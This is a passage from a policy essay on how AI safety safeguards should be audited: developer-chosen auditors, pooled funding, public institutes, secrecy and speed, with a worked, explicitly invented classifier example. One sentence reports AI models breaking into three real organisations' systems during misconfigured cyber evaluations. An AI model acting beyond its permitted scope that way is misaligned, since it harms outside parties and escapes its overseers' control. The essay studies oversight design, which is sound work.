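| UK AISI and CAISI | The institute, with the developer's agreement | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to | Varies from test to test |
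| White House accord | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | No legal minimum | No legal minimum |
| Embedded evaluators | No legal rule | No legal rule | No legal minimum | No legal minimum |

### The case against choosing your own auditor

Most of these arrangements let the developer choose. Supporters of private verification defend this by arguing that officials understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that any rule officials write may soon be out of date. They expect private verifiers to keep their standards current because verifiers work closer to the technology and compete with one another. AI Frontiers summarises this argument and then criticises it. Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea as "regulatory markets", would have the government license the verifiers and hold them to the safety outcomes it wants.

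But a verifier can also win customers by being lenient, and the government would need much of the expertise it was trying to do without in order to detect this.

Letting the developer choose the auditor can distort an estimate even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors use different methods and would estimate a classifier's r at 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. A developer that wants approval hires the one whose past reports were the most favourable, so the regulator sees 60%. If the expected loss is $500 million a year and the classifier costs $250 million, that estimate implies a net benefit of $50 million. The average estimate of 40% implies a net loss of $50 million. A developer that opposed a mandate would hire the auditor whose estimate is 20%.

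Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would prevent this kind of shopping. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. To supervise the auditors, they propose a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

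The paper recommends that the companies closest to the state of the art move soon to the second of its four levels of assurance, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. Several of its authors work for organisations that test AI models or insure against AI risks, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. They know the work well, but their employers could gain from a rule requiring more of it.

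### A common pool

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Leading developers would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

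The sums look large enough. If eight developers each paid the minimum of $10 million, the fund would have $80 million a year, enough for 200 assessors at an assumed $400,000 each for salary and equipment.

But voluntary contributions would let developers put pressure on the fund. If one developer provided $50 million of the fund's $150 million and disliked a report on its classifier, it could threaten to leave, which would cut the fund's income by a third. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, supply the first money and bring in the founding members. The developers might then influence who chooses the assessors.

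A compulsory levy would remove the threat to leave, and two states already have a way to collect one. Illinois can charge large developers a proportionate share of the cost of administering its law. New York does something similar, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Neither state uses the money to pay assessors, but a legislature could extend the levy to cover them. The state could then assign assessors at random, as researchers did in the Gujarat experiment, where false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

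Koivula and Tlaie support their case with the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from it. A pool that paid only for audits wouldn't remove that conflict of interest if assessors could still sell advice to the developers they assess. California's AB 1405 addresses it more directly by banning business relationships that could impair an auditor's judgement and stopping auditors from assessing systems they helped build.

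### Should governments do the testing themselves?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audits in nine other regulated industries and recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could test models from the outside and examine a company's management and security. The paper's main reasons for involving public bodies are the severity of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying developers' claims. It estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of staff.

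This division makes sense for safeguards against biological or chemical weapons. Testing them realistically requires people who know which details would help an attacker, and a government may not want a private firm to hold a list of those details. It makes less sense to use scarce government specialists to measure how much computing a classifier uses, since an ordinary engineer could do that.

A public body also faces political pressure and can't easily match the salaries that developers pay. Private auditors struggle to match them too, but a levy would help auditors more than a public body, because many governments limit what they pay their own staff.

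*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers four options for who should design the tests: the government, the government working with contractors, outside groups funded by grants, and the AI companies. It proposes deciding first who is able to develop a particular test and then who is suitable, taking account of conflicts of interest. For example, an AI company may be the only one able to write a test that depends on the inner workings of its model, but may be unsuitable to set the pass mark.

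This matters even when the developer doesn't run the test. For example, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that UK AISI used to test GPT-5.5's safeguards. Another developer could supply requests that its classifier handles unusually well.

### Six arrangements compared

The table rates the main ways to estimate a safety measure's cost or effectiveness. The ratings are judgements based on evidence from AI and other industries, and any of these methods could do much worse than its rating if badly run.

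| Estimator | Stake in the result | Access | Skill | Speed | Expense | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Large, in a direction that depends on what it wants | Complete | High | Days or weeks | Low | Weak, because a bad estimate is hard to distinguish from a lie |
| Developer, with independent review | Large for the developer, small for the reviewer | Complete for the developer, partial for the reviewer | High, if the reviewer understands the developer's model | Months | Moderate | Good if both sets of figures are public |
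| Auditor the developer hires | Wants the next contract | Good, but on the developer's terms | Varies | Weeks or months | Moderate, paid by the developer | Weak unless someone inspects auditors |
| Assessor assigned and paid from a pool | Small | Good only with a legal right to it | Varies, with few qualified teams | Slower at first, while the team learns the system | High, shared by the industry | Good with backchecks |
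| Public institute | No commercial stake, but some political pressure | By agreement or by law | High in security, harder to maintain elsewhere | Depends on staffing | High, paid by taxpayers | To ministers and the legislature |
| Insurer | Loses money if it underestimates the risk, up to the policy limit | Whatever it demands before selling a policy | Low so far for AI catastrophes | Slow until a market exists | Included in the premium | To its owners |

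Developers should probably estimate the cost of a measure themselves, and an independent reviewer should check their figures. The developer has the accounts, and the reviewer can check most of them against meters, invoices and payrolls without building a separate estimate. NICE's appraisals of new drugs in England already work this way.

An assigned assessor or a public institute is better for testing a safeguard. A tester has to decide which attacks to try and when to stop, and a reviewer of the report can't easily tell whether the tester gave up early. Removing the tester's financial interest is therefore more important than removing the accountant's.

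An auditor hired by the developer shares the developer's interest and has less access than the developer does. Such an audit is still better than none, because an auditor with a reputation to protect may refuse to sign a false report. Regulators should give it less weight than an assigned assessor's work. Illinois requires developers to hire their own auditors.

### Too few experts

Every option except leaving the estimates to the developer alone requires outside experts, who are scarce. The Mondaq article cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed Illinois's computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in 2026. Illinois requires one audit per company and exempts companies with less revenue, so the number of audits will grow more slowly than the number of models, but anyone assessing r has to examine individual models.

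The people who could do this work also move between employers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show that a strict ban on recent links to developers would exclude many of the people a regulator would want. They don't suggest that anything is wrong with the report.

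The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 partly for this kind of reason. According to Citizen Portal, which summarises public hearings, the Chamber considered the bill "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards, so a registry would encourage audits of questionable quality. Some of the Chamber's members might have to pay for those audits, but its objection is fair for r, which nobody has an accepted way to calculate. The objection is much weaker for computing costs or refusal rates, which a second team can remeasure. A supporter of the bill compared AI audits with audits of financial statements, but financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply, and no such rules exist for r.

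Badly configured outside tests can also cause harm. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic later paused external cyber evaluations.

### Secrets and speed

Illinois lets developers protect security and trade secrets by requiring auditors to work on the developer's premises and forbidding them to take notes or keep copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, in which only part of the audit team sees the most sensitive material, or an AI system summarises material too sensitive to hand over. An auditor relying on those summaries would need to know who built the system and whether it leaves out anything unfavourable to the developer.

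Rules like these can prevent anyone from repeating the audit. If the first auditor leaves without any records, a second one can't find out whether a surprising result came from a different classifier, a different test or a mistake. California's AB 1405 instead requires registered auditors to keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years. As a compromise, the developer could store a sealed copy of the test data that it can't alter, and the regulator could decide who may open it. The regulator could publish the total cost and the range for r without revealing how to defeat the safeguard.

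Annual audits are also slow compared with the technology. Suppose a developer replaces its classifier every two months and publishes each audit a month after receiving it. By the time the next audit is published, the previous one will describe a classifier that the company has since replaced about six times. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking things that change slowly, such as management, at long intervals, and reviewing a system again after a major release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover daily changes.

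A regulator may still have to decide before an outside estimate is ready. It could then approve the product using the developer's figure, with the approval ending after a few months unless an assessor has confirmed that figure. A developer that wanted to keep its product on sale would have a reason to cooperate quickly. A developer resisting a mandate would have a reason to delay, so the regulator should adopt the mandate provisionally and review it sooner if the developer cooperates.

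### One classifier from proposal to check

Suppose a regulator is considering whether to make a leading developer add a new safeguard classifier, and the developer opposes it. All the figures here are invented. As in the first section's example, the expected loss without the classifier is $500 million a year.

The developer supplies the cost records. It claims that the classifier would cost $140 million a year, made up of $70 million for computing, $25 million for staff and $45 million in lost sales. It must hand over the meter readings, payroll and sales data behind each figure. A senior manager signs these records, so a false one could lead to a fine.

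An accounting team assigned by the regulator reviews the claim. It finds that $25 million of the computing was for research that the developer would have done anyway, which leaves $45 million. The payroll supports the staff figure. In a trial, the developer turned the classifier on for a random half of its customers. They didn't cancel noticeably more often than the others, so the team removes the lost sales from the claim.

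The team then adds a cost that the developer had left out. The classifier would refuse 5 million requests a year, and reviewers who read a random sample judge 60% of them, or 3 million, harmless. If each harmless refusal costs the user $10, this adds $30 million and brings the reviewed cost to $100 million a year. That figure could range from $85 million, if each harmless refusal costs the user $5, to $130 million, if it costs $20.

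A different team tests the classifier. The regulator assigns the team from a pool and pays it from a levy, and a public institute writes the test requests because they concern biological weapons. The testers report how long they took to get past the classifier, how many attempts failed and what access they had. They don't estimate r, which also depends on the attackers.

The public institute combines the figures. It asks the security services about likely attackers and concludes that r is probably about 40% but could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

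| Assumptions | Loss prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable | $125 million | $130 million | −$5 million |
| Most likely | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Most favourable | $375 million | $85 million | $290 million |

The institute publishes all three rows and explains what would change the answer. For example, if the annual chance of a catastrophe were 0.5% instead of 1%, the most likely case would only break even. The developer and its critics can respond before the regulator decides. The regulator makes the decision itself and gives its reasons, because how much risk the public should accept is a political question that neither the testers nor the economists can answer.

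Before the rule takes effect, the institute records which safeguards the developer already uses, so that someone can reconstruct the baseline later. It also records forecasts that a year's data could prove wrong, including the computing bill, the number of harmless requests refused and how long new testers will need to get past the classifier.

A year later, a third team checks those forecasts. Computing costs have fallen from $45 million to $15 million, but refusals of harmless requests have doubled to 6 million, which costs users $60 million. With staff costs unchanged, the total cost is still $100 million.

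The team also finds that new attackers get past the classifier in three weeks, whereas the first testers needed ten. The institute lowers its most likely r to 15%, so the classifier now prevents $75 million of expected loss and the rule has a net cost of $25 million a year. The regulator can ask for a stronger classifier or withdraw the rule. The developer shouldn't choose the third team, because it would welcome a withdrawal. The institute shouldn't choose the team either, because it would be choosing who evaluates its own forecast.

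The laws in force or agreed at the end of 2026 would require very little of this. In Illinois, the developer would describe the classifier in its framework, and an auditor of its choice would check that it had followed the framework. The European Commission could order a test if it was investigating a serious risk. No official would have to collect the cost records, combine them with the test results or check a year later whether the estimate was right.
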